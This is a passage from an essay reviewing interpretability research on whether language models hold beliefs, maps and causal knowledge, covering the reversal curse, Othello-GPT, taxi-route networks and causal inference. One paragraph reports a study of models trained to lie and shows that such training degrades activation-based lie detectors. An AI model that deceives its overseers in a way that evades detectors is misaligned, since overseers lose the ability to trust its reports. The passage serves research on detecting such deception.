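Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards "TRUE":

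effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements),

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raises the former to 0.42, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. This was the effect they obtained in the 13-billion-weight model with a direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97.

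But the direction fitted to likely and unlikely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, although it predicted truth poorly. In the list of Spanish words, true statements are nearly always the probable ones (correlation 0.95), so part of the result may be due to probability. Repeating the experiment on negated statements would be more convincing.

A more basic limitation, which Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, is that they used only uncontroversial statements. A statement like "Paris is in France" is both true and commonly believed, so the direction they found could represent "commonly believed" instead of "true". Statements that many people still make although they are no longer true, such as "The capital of Burundi is Bujumbura", would help to separate the two. The model could track such a change only if its corpus included reports of it.

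### What it would take to call it a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief. Roughly, the state should be right about things the model can be expected to know (accuracy) and fit together logically, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its denial as true (coherence). It should also work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should rely on it when it produces answers (use).

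Marks and Tegmark's direction does fairly well on accuracy, and its transfer from numbers to Spanish is some evidence of uniformity. In the negation results, coherence depends on the layer. The evidence for use comes from a task in which the model labels statements as true or false. That evidence would be more relevant to Burundi if changing the direction also changed what the model says when someone asks for travel advice.

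Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, gives a further reason for caution. He trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. He then tested four lie detectors. Two probed the model's activations, one used its output probabilities, and one read its written reasoning. On 31 open models that had only been told to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the first three did much worse. The one that read the written reasoning still worked well, with an accuracy of 0.82 (averaged over lies and honest answers), but it had an advantage because Cooney had checked the beliefs in the same way. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

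### South of Rwanda, north of Burundi

Coherence also requires facts to survive being turned round. If Burundi is south of Rwanda, then Rwanda is north of Burundi, and nobody has to learn this separately. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models did have to. They invented 30 facts of each kind about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and trained GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each. Half the facts always had the name first, and the other half always had the description first. Then they asked about each fact in both directions:

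| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When Berglund and colleagues gave a model a description that had always followed the name in training, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the list. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts stated both ways made no difference.

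The cause seems to lie in what the training penalty covers. When a model trains on "Burundi is south of Rwanda", the penalty for the word "Rwanda" is −ln P("Rwanda" | "Burundi is south of"). Reducing this penalty changes the weights so that "Burundi" leads to "Rwanda". There is also a penalty for the word "Burundi", but the model predicts that word before "Rwanda" appears, so it isn't trained to get from "Rwanda" to "Burundi". Berglund and colleagues offer this only as a sketch of an explanation.

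The order of the names is therefore what matters. "The country to the south of Rwanda is" repeats the word "south" from the training sentence, but to complete it the model must get from "Rwanda" to "Burundi". If the result carries over to directions, a model that had met the fact only as "Burundi is south of Rwanda" should fail on Shanahan's own example. Berglund and colleagues left spatial relations to future work. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the problem for any relation and its inverse, which includes spatial relations. It also warns against merely swapping the names, which would give the false sentence "Rwanda is south of Burundi".

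In practice, a large corpus mentions Burundi and Rwanda in both orders many times, so an ordinary model can get both questions right without reversing anything. The problem should show up with obscure facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79 per cent of the time, but when the researchers gave it those parents' names, it could name the child only 33 per cent of the time. It knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and couldn't say who her son is. (Berglund and colleagues don't know what was in GPT-4's corpus, and it may have learned to avoid questions about private people. Bare Llama models showed the same gap, though.)

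When the invented facts were in the prompt, almost every size of GPT-3 reversed them with 100 per cent accuracy. The weights don't have to connect the names in this case, because both are in the text. If the prompt contains "Burundi is south of Rwanda" and later mentions Rwanda again, the model can use attention to find the first "Rwanda" and copy "Burundi" from nearby. So the models could carry out the inference, but they couldn't retrieve the fact from their weights when given only the second name.

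People also have trouble recalling things in reverse. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and many Tom Cruise fans would struggle to place his mother's name, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But someone who has just learned that Daphne Barrington directed a film will at least find her name familiar when the film comes up, and Berglund and colleagues know of no failure in people as complete as the one in GPT-3.

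Researchers have since found several remedies. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. On one reversal task GLM got about 80 per cent right and Llama none, and a new way of fine-tuning Llama raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact ("Rwanda of south is Burundi"). They argue that a bigger corpus wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because most facts are rare in a corpus of any size, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in a different way and got a model with a billion weights to answer 50 per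 cent of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

These results show that networks of this kind can learn to reverse facts, but not that the repaired models store one fact and read it both ways. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had learned to reverse and found little sign of a single shared record. Their measurements fit two separate entries better, one for each direction. They also found that reversal worked only if training had made the model predict each of the two names from the other. A model like that knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but it probably stores this separately from the fact that Rwanda is north of Burundi.

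A model with a map would not need to store separately that Burundi is south of Rwanda and that Rwanda is north of Burundi, because it could work out both from the countries' latitudes. Nothing similar connects Daphne Barrington with her film, so the reversal curse shows a weakness in how models learn arbitrary pairs and may tell us less about facts that fit into a larger structure.

### City 50337

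Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested what models do with facts that fit into such a structure. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on short statements about their distances and directions from other cities. One gave the distance between City 50337 and Santiago as 11,800 kilometres, and another put City 50337 north of Kinshasa. (The paper's summary mentions only the distances.) None of the statements gave a coded city's real name.

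One distance puts City 50337 on a circle around Santiago. A second distance, 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, gives another circle that crosses the first at two points, and a third distance determines which point is the city. To make this harder, Treutlein and colleagues used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, added random errors of up to 200 kilometres and rounded the results. The errors and rounding also prevented the model from matching the figures exactly with distances it had memorised.

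When asked to name the city, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also use what it had learned without writing out any reasoning. When asked to pick a food that people commonly eat in City 50337 from five options, where the four wrong ones came from nearby countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. GPT-4 did much better.

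This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model trained on text can only repeat associations from that text. "City 50337" had never appeared near "France" or "boeuf bourguignon". The model had to combine many separate statements, infer a city that none of them named, and use what it had learned earlier about that city. The edits that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome often failed to spread to related facts, but here the model drew consequences from statements that the researchers never spelled out.

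The result is weaker evidence that GPT-3.5 located the city on a map. The model could predict all the distances from City 50337 simply by processing its name the way it processes "Paris". It may have learned roughly how far Paris is from hundreds of cities without having coordinates for any of them. Everything it has learned about Paris, including the food, would then apply to City 50337 too. That would still be a new inference from text, but it would require only a good match between two sets of distances.

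Frequency interfered here too. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Yet it could distinguish London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. Treutlein and colleagues attributed the mistake to a bias towards famous cities, and took this bias into account when choosing their five cities. The 56 per cent therefore applies to some of the best-known cities in the world, and the model would probably do far worse if the hidden city were Gitega.

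GPT-3.5 could identify the city after training on the statements but essentially failed when up to 200 of them were in the prompt instead. This is the opposite of the reversal curse, where GPT-3 could reverse a fact from the prompt but not one from training. Reversing a fact only requires finding one sentence, while locating a city requires combining many numbers, which is difficult without intermediate steps. Treutlein and colleagues didn't let the models reason in writing about the statements in the prompt, and newer models that do so might well succeed.

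### Asking for directions

The same experiment included a simple test of directions. After training, the model correctly answered every question about the direction between a coded city and known cities that hadn't appeared in the training data. But most questions were about places thousands of kilometres apart, and a rough idea of the continents is enough to know that Paris is north of Kinshasa.

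*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) tested newer models on questions about imagined scenes, where no memorised fact can help. The models did worse when the answer was an intermediate direction such as north-east than when it was north, south, east or west. The paper recommends testing real places next, and points to 14 questions by Fulman and colleagues that test whether models make the same mistakes as people about directions between cities.

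A well-known mistake of this kind is to think that Reno, Nevada, is east of San Diego, California. Reno is further west, but most people get this wrong because they infer each city's position from its state's, and Nevada is east of California. Questions like this could help show whether a model has locations for individual places or only for the regions they belong to, a distinction that has been hard to make with probes.

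Burundi and Rwanda are a similar case because the border between them isn't straight. Kirundo, in northern Burundi, is a few kilometres further north than Kibeho, in southern Rwanda. A model that reasoned only from "Burundi is south of Rwanda" would wrongly conclude that Kirundo is south of Kibeho, and so would Bob unless he looked at a map.

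## World models in board games, city streets and planetary orbits

A world model is an internal structure that corresponds to the structure of some domain. A map with Kirundo north of Kibeho would be a small example. Researchers use the term in at least three senses. In the weakest, a probe can decode the structure from a network's activations, as Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did with latitudes in Llama-2. In a stronger sense, the network also uses the structure, so changing the structure changes the output to match. The most demanding sense, which is close to Marcus's, requires a structure complete enough to support new tasks, such as finding a way round a closed road.

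All three are hard to test in a model trained on general text, because nobody has a full list of the facts about Rwanda, or of the words that could acceptably follow a sentence about it. Researchers therefore also train networks from scratch on small artificial domains, such as a board game or the streets of one city. They know exactly what the network has seen, and a short program can work out what the true state of the domain is after any sequence and which continuations are possible.

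### A board inside a network trained on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player's disc is on each square.

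Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4 followed by D6. The training data didn't include the rules, a picture of the board or any indication of which squares were neighbours. The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. There are far too many possible games for Othello-GPT to have memorised them all. When Li and colleagues left out every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

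They then fitted probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, not much better than the figure of about 27 per cent for an untrained network. But a more flexible probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong in the best layer.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were fitted to the wrong categories. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose the activations contain a number m, which is +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and another number t, which is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear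 probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour. When Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, the probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

Li and colleagues edited this board to find out whether the network uses it. Suppose Black is about to move and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black may play on the empty square, because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be legal only if it trapped a disc in another direction. Li and colleagues left the list of moves unchanged and adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. If the network uses the board to choose moves, its predictions should then fit the altered board.

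They mostly did. For each case, Li and colleagues took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. It was even lower, at 0.06, on boards that no legal game can produce and that therefore can't have appeared in the network's training data. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors just by adding a probe's direction to the activations, and 0.02 when they erased a disc instead of changing its colour.

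So Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board that researchers can decode and the network uses. Baldwin (2024) repeated the linear probes and edits in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also found that the edits worked almost perfectly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

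### One board or many local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can first read the whole board correctly. When few empty squares remain, most of them are legal moves, so the network may find them by a simpler method. But edits to the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with only 0.112 errors on average, so it seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

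*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post from 2024, takes this objection further by arguing that the network computes the state of the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. One rule might be that if White has just played A4 while B4 was black and C4 was white, B4 is now white. The network would need another rule for the same pattern one row down, whereas a person who has learned Othello applies one rule everywhere.

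A person can also replay the game, updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the model can't perform the updates one after another. One commenter on the post thought a large collection of local rules might be close to the best such a network can do.

The objection is mainly about how the network computes the board, and the edits show that later layers use the result either way. Surveyors also combine many local measurements, and the result is still a map. But a collection of separate rules could have gaps that rarely matter in ordinary games and become obvious in an unusual position or a new task. So the objection is a reason to doubt that the network has a world model in the most demanding sense.

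### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network has learned a domain completely. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with another game, in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move from more than 99 per cent of positions.

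Their main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on routes written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "N NW E". Some transformers were trained only on the shortest routes, some on the fastest routes when traffic slowed certain streets, and others on random walks. All of them predicted legal turns nearly 100 per cent of the time. When the transformer trained on the shortest routes was given pairs of places that weren't in its training data, 97 per cent of the routes it produced were the shortest possible.

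One of their tests, called compression, checks whether a network treats different routes to the same place alike. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same sequences of turns are open to both. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first route, then checked whether it gave every turn in them a probability above 1 per cent after the second. The network failed the test if even one continuation did not meet that threshold.

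The other test, distinction, checks whether a network distinguishes between routes that lead to different places. Suppose a taxi at one corner can go north and then east, but a taxi at another corner can't, because the next street is one-way. The network should accept "N E" after a route to the first corner and reject it after a route to the second. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences in the network's output that are real.

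| Routes in training | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the networks' routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and invented a street only when a route required one. The map from the random-walk network included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To test whether a network with a correct map could produce this result through occasional errors in its routes, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

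They then forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with another legal one. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. It fell to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent of turns, and to zero when they replaced half. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns at random, and 51 per cent when they always chose the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

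Othello networks differed in the same way. Li and colleagues had trained one network on random games and another on championship games, which contain only the moves that strong players choose. The championship network scored zero on compression, whereas the random-game network scored 0.98. With 10 per cent of moves replaced at random, the championship network completed only 5 per cent of games legally, compared with 97 per cent for the random-game network. Li and colleagues edited the internal board of the random-game network, so their edits can't show that networks trained on expert play represent the board equally well.

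### Networks that lose their place on a good map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk taxi network had a good map but gave bad directions because it lost track of where the car was. Vafa and colleagues had inferred the network's map mainly from the routes it produced, so they couldn't easily tell whether the map was bad or the network had failed to use a good one.

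Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in the network's activations for each intersection, and could read the taxi's current position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network's next move led from the new position to the destination. This never happened without the edit, and happened 8 per cent of the time when they used the direction for a random intersection.

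Beckmann and colleagues tested for streets by activating an intersection's direction, giving the network a move and recording which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. This test requires only links between intersections, just as links were enough for the families in Qin and colleagues' prompts. A probe also recovered latitude and longitude from the intersections' directions with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues didn't show that the network uses these coordinates.

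The network does use a compass, a circular pattern in its activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues set this pattern to a chosen direction, the taxi went roughly that way over the next 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18 degrees. When they removed the pattern, the moves stayed legal but the network became much worse at reaching distant destinations. This is closer to evidence that a network uses "south of" than anything in the Llama-2 experiments, though each ride had a new prompt that specified the destination.

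The map can fail because its directions overlap. The network represents 4,516 intersections with 1,600 numbers, and the direction for each intersection is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's. If the true intersection has a strength of 100, the neighbour has a reading of 100 × cos 48° ≈ 67. The gap of 33 is usually enough to tell them apart. If the strength drops to 20, the gap is less than 7, and a little noise can make the neighbour look like the taxi's position.

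The strength drops most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary rides but 5.4 per cent of those in the rides used to draw the map. Confusing two intersections often does no harm, since intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. When the confusion leads to an illegal move, a program that assumes the route is valid has to draw a street that doesn't exist.

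Beckmann and colleagues also questioned what the compression test measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place. The activations showed the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When the researchers moved the destination further away without changing the two routes, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. So a failed test can mean that the network made an error later on, rather than that it treated the same corner as two places.

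Reinforcing the correct position throughout each ride raised the share of legal rides from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, and success in the detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. These improvements support the explanation, but many failures remain, particularly with detours. Vafa and colleagues had also found that the maps looked similar when the journeys came from the training distribution, so unusually long journeys may be only part of the explanation.

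In the networks trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position reliably at only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections, and a probe for streets found the right next intersection at most 24 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the right intersection in over 90 per cent of examples, but that figure is an average over positions on ordinary routes and doesn't require the probe to work at each intersection. Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion therefore looks right for these networks, which gave the best directions, but wrong, or at least too strong, for the random-walk network.

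### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other things, such as falling apples:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them. Twice the distance means a quarter of the force.

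In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits in new ones almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. If the model already used masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough.

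The model predicted forces poorly even for our own solar system, for which it had seen 1 per cent of the true values. Vafa and colleagues also gave it examples from thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

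The network may have learned nothing about forces, or it may have learned something it couldn't apply to the new task. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers more specific explanations. In the original experiment, each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens with unrelated starting values, as if 1.01 and 1.02 were different words. The network had to learn from the data which tokens stood for nearby positions. It did so only roughly (a linear probe predicted the tokens' numbers with an R² of 0.86), and without accurate distances it's hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

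Liu and colleagues trained new networks on actual coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. These networks predicted orbits well, but whether a probe could accurately recover forces depended on how many past positions they received. The reason is in this approximation for a planet's next position:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

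Suppose one of a planet's coordinates was 1.00 and is now 0.99. Without any force, it would be 0.98 next, but if gravity contributes another −0.01, it will be 0.97. A network that receives only the last two positions has to work out gravity's contribution, and a probe could read the force from such a network with an R² of 0.999. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. A probe could read the ellipse's dimensions from that network with an R² of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

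The networks that fitted ellipses also predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately, because they were less sensitive to noise. Training for good predictions therefore did not favor Newton's approach over Kepler's. These networks had still learned real structure in the orbits, though it is a poor fit for tasks other than prediction.

This reply is weaker than Beckmann and colleagues' on the taxis. Liu and colleagues only used probes, so they showed that the force can be decoded from the network, but not that the network uses it. They also didn't train the two-position network on a new task to see whether it would apply the law there. The suns in the original experiment had different masses, but theirs all had the same mass, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position.

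The 2025 paper also tested transfer in Othello. Networks trained on moves tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues then trained one of these networks to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Training on moves still helped with another task, predicting which player had more discs. A transformer trained this way reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch.

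### From small domains to general text

Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi network are counterexamples to the claim that training on next-token prediction can only produce a list of which tokens tend to follow which. They remove one general reason for thinking a language model couldn't have a map of Africa, though they don't show that it has one.

These models were trained only on legal moves, while the ordinary text used to train a language model includes mistakes, novels and out-of-date atlases. Othello-GPT was also trained on 20 million games played on the same 64 squares, but a language model's corpus may contain only a handful of sentences about a minor road in northern Burundi.

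People also write about the routes they normally take, much as championship players choose good moves, so a corpus will contain more reports of the usual road from Kigali to Bujumbura than of wrong turns. If the taxi results carry over, a model could describe the usual journey well but do badly when a closed bridge forces a detour.

Training on a general corpus, however, rewards many uses of the same facts, such as giving distances, naming neighbours and describing journeys. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes transformers trained on seven geometric tasks, separately and in combination. A probe could recover coordinates from most of the networks trained on one task, but their internal layouts differed a lot from task to task. Networks trained on two tasks had more regular layouts. The variety of a corpus may therefore partly make up for the shortage of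 unusual routes, though nobody can infer from seven geometric tasks how much it would help with Burundi.

Researchers have tried versions of both Vafa tests on general language models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people in three seats. Two sets of clues can leave the same seating arrangements possible, and the compression test checks whether a model then accepts the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough clues for a full answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression. Llama-3 70B solved 98 per cent of those puzzles and scored 0.25. Both models are now old, and a low score doesn't show whether a model misunderstood the clues or made a mistake later in its reasoning.

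The 2025 paper gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training data must have contained Newton's law of gravity many times. But the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. The result is evidence that a model can fail to apply a law it could easily state, but very weak evidence about whether it could apply the law if asked to.

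Researchers could adapt the compression test to the Rwanda sentence. "The country to the south of Rwanda" and "the country whose capital is Gitega" both describe Burundi, so a model should give the same currency, languages and neighbours after either description. If it gave different answers, it might have two conflicting sets of facts about Burundi, or it might have one good set and have taken the first description to mean Tanzania. Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell which.

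## From correlation to knowledge of causes

A model could pass such a test, and have an accurate map of every border in Africa, without knowing anything about causes. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" is a fact about position, and you can't infer from it what would happen if someone closed the border or built a road. Conversely, a fuel trader in Kigali might know exactly what a closure does to prices without knowing which neighbour lies to the south. So when Marcus says that correlations aren't "causal, semantic models", he is asking for two separate things, a causal model and a semantic one.

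The standard account of causal knowledge, meaning knowledge of what an intervention would change, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) sets out his three levels of question: what we would observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different.

### Coffee and malaria

Suppose half of a region's districts are high in the hills and half are low. Coffee grows in 80 per cent of the high districts and 20 per cent of the low ones. Malaria affects 10 per cent of people in high districts and 50 per cent in low ones, whatever they grow, because the mosquitoes do better where it's warm. All the districts have equal populations, and all the figures are invented. A survey that recorded only coffee and malaria would divide the population like this:

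| | Malaria | No malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee districts | 9% | 41% |
| Other districts | 21% | 29% |

The malaria rate is 9/50 = 18 per cent in coffee districts and 21/50 = 42 per cent elsewhere. In symbols, P(malaria | coffee) = 0.18, where the bar means "given that we observe". A health minister might conclude that coffee protects people and order every district to plant it. But the rate would stay at 10 per cent in the hills and 50 per cent in the lowlands, so for the whole region

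P(malaria | do(coffee)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30.

Here "do" marks an intervention. Both calculations average the same two rates, 10 and 50 per cent, but weight them differently. If we observe that a district grows coffee, it is probably high, so the rate for the hills, 10 per cent, gets a weight of 0.8 and the average is 18 per cent. Planting coffee doesn't raise any hills, so after the minister's order the weight is still 0.5 and the average is 30 per cent. The rate was also 30 per cent before the order, so planting coffee would not have changed it.

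The third level concerns particular cases, such as whether a woman with malaria in a coffee district would have caught it if her district had grown maize. Even an experiment might not settle this. Suppose it found a malaria rate of 30 per cent both with and without coffee. Coffee might make no difference to anyone. Or the income from it might pay for nets that protect some people, while standing water on the plantations leads to infections in an equal number of others. The average effect is zero in both cases, but only in the second might the woman have stayed healthy without coffee.

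### Two regions with the same figures

Imagine another region where the survey produces the same table, but altitude makes no difference and coffee does protect people. Planting it everywhere there would bring the rate down to 18 per cent. Nobody could tell from the table which of the two regions they were in. A larger survey wouldn't help, because it would only estimate the same four percentages more precisely.

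It would help to record altitude, since we could then work out the rates separately for high and low districts and average them with weights of one half. This is the formula that Elazar and colleagues applied to word counts. But it works only if we already know how the third variable fits in. Suppose the survey recorded wealth instead, and that coffee makes 80 per cent of the districts that grow it wealthy, while only 20 per cent of the others are. Malaria affects 10 per cent of people in wealthy districts and 50 per cent in poor ones. If we replace "high" by "wealthy", every figure in the survey is the same as before. Yet planting coffee everywhere would now make 80 per cent of districts wealthy, and the malaria rate would fall to

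0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

The averaging formula would wrongly give 0.30. We know which calculation to use because we know that coffee can raise a district's income but not its altitude, and that knowledge isn't in the survey. An experiment wouldn't require it. If a coin toss decided which districts planted coffee, high and low districts would be equally likely to get it, and any difference in malaria beyond chance would be due to the coffee.

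According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observations of a system are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions on it without assumptions about what causes what. If a corpus is just a very large set of observations, the theorem seems to rule out causal knowledge for any model trained on text, whatever its size.

### Causes that people have written down

Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, pointed to a "loop hole", which is that people write down causes as well as observations. A corpus may contain the sentence "Altitude determines both where coffee grows and where malaria spreads", which supplies the assumption that the survey lacked. It may also contain reports of trials in which villages received mosquito nets by lottery. The model is still trained only on which words follow which, but some of those words describe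 the results of interventions that people carried out.

Their main example is a real correlation between countries' chocolate consumption per person and their number of Nobel laureates per person (r = 0.791). Nobody expects giving people chocolate to produce more laureates, and national income is a plausible common cause. Someone with only the chocolate and prize figures couldn't establish that income explains the correlation, but someone who had read an article about it could repeat the explanation. Similarly, one can learn that altitude lowers temperature by working it out from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, or by reading it on Wikipedia.

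In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević and colleagues turned this into a conjecture. They proposed that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimised the training penalty. Such a model would learn correlations among causal statements. It would also learn false causal claims, since the causes people write about may not be real. The word "malaria" comes from the Italian for "bad air", and many old books blame the disease on swamp air.

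They admitted that the conjecture would be very hard to prove, since one would have to find the relevant statements in the corpus and show that these were the best answers as measured by the training penalty. They tested only how well models answered questions. Some of the questions gave a chain, such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 got nine of 20 right, and GPT-4 got all 20. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 also got all 20, though it may have been copying the reasoning in the examples. GPT-4 may have seen an earlier version of the questions, which was online before its training.

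One of their results fits poorly with the conjecture. They also asked about invented causes and effects called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly without being given examples. Presumably no training corpus contained the statement that a Quab causes a Wahrg. GPT-4 only had to combine causal links given in the prompt, but even this modest inference goes beyond reciting a stored causal fact.

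The earlier study had found signs that the models did pick up the direction of causes. When Willig and colleagues asked Meta's OPT model whether two things were "causally related", it tended to answer yes for almost any pair. When they asked whether one caused the other, it often answered yes in only one direction, and its answers improved. But GPT-3's answers about which things were connected could change when only the wording of the question changed.

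Learning about causes from text doesn't by itself disqualify a model from knowing them. Bob has never run a trial of mosquito nets, and if he knows that mosquitoes carry malaria, he learned it at school. Willig and colleagues also note that people usually recall that it's colder higher up without looking at measurements. They suggest that when a task involves only familiar cases, it may not matter whether a model understands a cause or merely knows about it. To find out whether a model can go beyond familiar cases, researchers need questions whose answers nobody has written down.

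### Inferring causes from correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called Corr2Cause, which uses letters in place of real things so that a model can't recall the answers. Each question lists which of its two to six variables are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal relation. The model has to decide whether that relation must hold, assuming there are no hidden variables.

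Take three variables where A and C are each correlated with B and with each other, but A and C are independent once we know B. Three causal arrangements fit:

- A causes B, and B causes C.
- C causes B, and B causes A.
- B causes both A and C.

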